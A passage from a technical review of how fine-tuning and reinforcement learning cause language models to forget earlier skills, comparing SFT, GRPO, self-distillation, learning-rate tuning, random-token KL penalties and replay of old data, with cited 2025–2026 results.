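The Llama model's KL suggests that training went far past the target. If a model raised its accuracy to 99% on every question and kept the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones, KL(π0‖πθ) would be at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, however hard the questions were. The Llama model drifted 39.3 nats. It trained twice on a fixed set of at most five answers per question, so it may have learned the particular wording of those samples as well as the distribution they came from. Overshooting can't fully explain the forgetting, because the Qwen model drifted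 only 3.0 nats and still lost 14 points.

Fresh samples reduce forgetting in SFT. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

DPG's target is close to the base model, it trains on a continuing supply of new samples, and its updates shrink as the model approaches the target. DPG should therefore forget less than SFT on outside data, even though both minimize a forward KL.

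Self-distillation is another way to combine a forward KL with the model's own samples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a copy of the model that sees an example answer in its prompt. The student writes its own answer without the example, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. In their experiments, models trained with this method, SDFT, learned more and forgot less than models trained with SFT. In the version that later researchers tested against SFT, the loss at each token is a forward KL from teacher to student.

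### How much depends on the learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that poor training settings cause much of the forgetting blamed on SFT. They repeated the MMLU experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, where SFT had lost 38.5 points. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost almost nothing on other tasks.

They then compared SFT with SDFT on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, choosing the settings for each method that maximized the gain on the new task minus the average drop on nine other kinds of task.

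| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT kept up on chemistry and tool use but was clearly worse on the bar exam. Choosing settings based only on the new task would have raised SFT's chemistry gain by 2.2 points and its loss elsewhere by 7.1 points. SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it also forgot badly at high ones. Most of the losses were on tests where the model writes out an answer, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The model may therefore still have some of the knowledge it seems to have forgotten, but have trouble producing a usable answer.

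This is a serious challenge to the 2025 results, but it doesn't overturn them. *RL's Razor* had already compared the best trade-offs over many settings, although its lowest SFT learning rate was 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues tried a lower rate and found that this reduced forgetting, but SFT couldn't reach the same accuracy, even with five times as many passes through the data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports the same problem and instead varies the rate during training, taking smaller steps on batches with high loss. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT directly to reinforcement learning in only a few cases, so a well-tuned comparison over many tasks is still missing.

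### When reinforcement learning forgets

A model can lose much of one earlier capability even when its average score barely changes. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen vision-language models on a single new task and looked at the worst result among ten benchmarks. After GRPO on questions from medical textbooks, a 2-billion-parameter model answered 99.8% of the new questions correctly, but its score on counting objects in pictures fell by 67% relative to the base model. Other scores rose in the same runs, so the average hardly moved. The researchers found far less forgetting in four text-only models, which agrees with the earlier studies.

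Luo and colleagues also found substantial forgetting when they trained such models on several recent visual tasks in a row. They suspect earlier studies found little forgetting because their benchmarks were old enough for the models to have seen similar material in pretraining. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent the forgetting in their experiments and made the new tasks harder to learn. This would be expected if the new prompts are too unlike the old ones for the penalty to preserve performance on the old ones.

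Kumar and colleagues therefore measure the drift on other inputs, which, surprisingly, can be meaningless. They feed the original model sequences of random tokens, record its next-token predictions, and penalize the trained model for departing from them. Over three tasks and three model sizes, the largest drop on any benchmark was 9.1%, compared with 36% under GRPO's ordinary KL penalty. With enough random sequences, the method protected the model better than it did with a curated set of real examples. Most of these results come from one run per setting, but the differences are large.

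Forgetting can also happen within the training task. Problems that the model always solves stop contributing to GRPO's updates, while harder problems continue to change the model. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by saving the successful answers from GRPO runs and using them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, pass@64 was 51.9% with the original order and 59.4% with the shuffled order. Replaying earlier successes during reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting and improved coverage.

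### Mixing in old data

The oldest remedy in this field is to keep training on old material. By 2022, researchers who trained models on human preferences had noticed losses on other tasks and called them an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI responded with PPO-ptx, which adds a term to the RLHF objective:

γ · E[log πθ(x)]

The average is over texts x from the pretraining data, and γ sets the strength of the term. Raising this average lowers the forward KL from the pretraining distribution to the model. The method thus combines a reward with a small amount of distribution matching, and the target distribution includes what the model should retain.

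The analysis by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan shows why replay works for SFT. If a share λ of the training data is old, the optimum keeps a share λ of old behavior instead of none. When training minimizes a reverse KL to a target that already includes the old behavior, replay doesn't change the optimum, but it ensures that small batches contain old examples. According to Kumar and colleagues, mixing in old data is effective in practice but complicates training. No feasible selection of old data covers everything a model can do. Random sequences may avoid this limitation if the results hold for larger models.

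Developers who control pretraining can also mix specialized fine-tuning data into it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) did this with a small share of the specialized data. The models then had less to learn during fine-tuning and forgot less general knowledge.

### What distribution matching has yet to show

The evidence against forgetting in the DPG experiments described earlier came from measuring drift from the base model or quality on the trained task. The experiments did not compare DPG with reward maximization on unrelated skills. DMPO scored almost the same as GRPO on visual reasoning outside the training domain, but that comparison is more a test of how well new skills transfer than of whether old ones are kept.

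The closest direct evidence comes from self-distillation. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models on programming problems and tested them on instruction following, open-ended chat and general knowledge. Its method, SDPO, had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO. SFT on fixed answers from the initial teacher learned less and forgot more. But SDPO's teacher is a version of the model itself, so the result doesn't show how well a fixed target such as π0·b would preserve other skills. To test that, one would train the same language model with DPG, GRPO and Self-SFT, tune each for retention, and compare their scores on unrelated tasks at equal accuracy on the new task.
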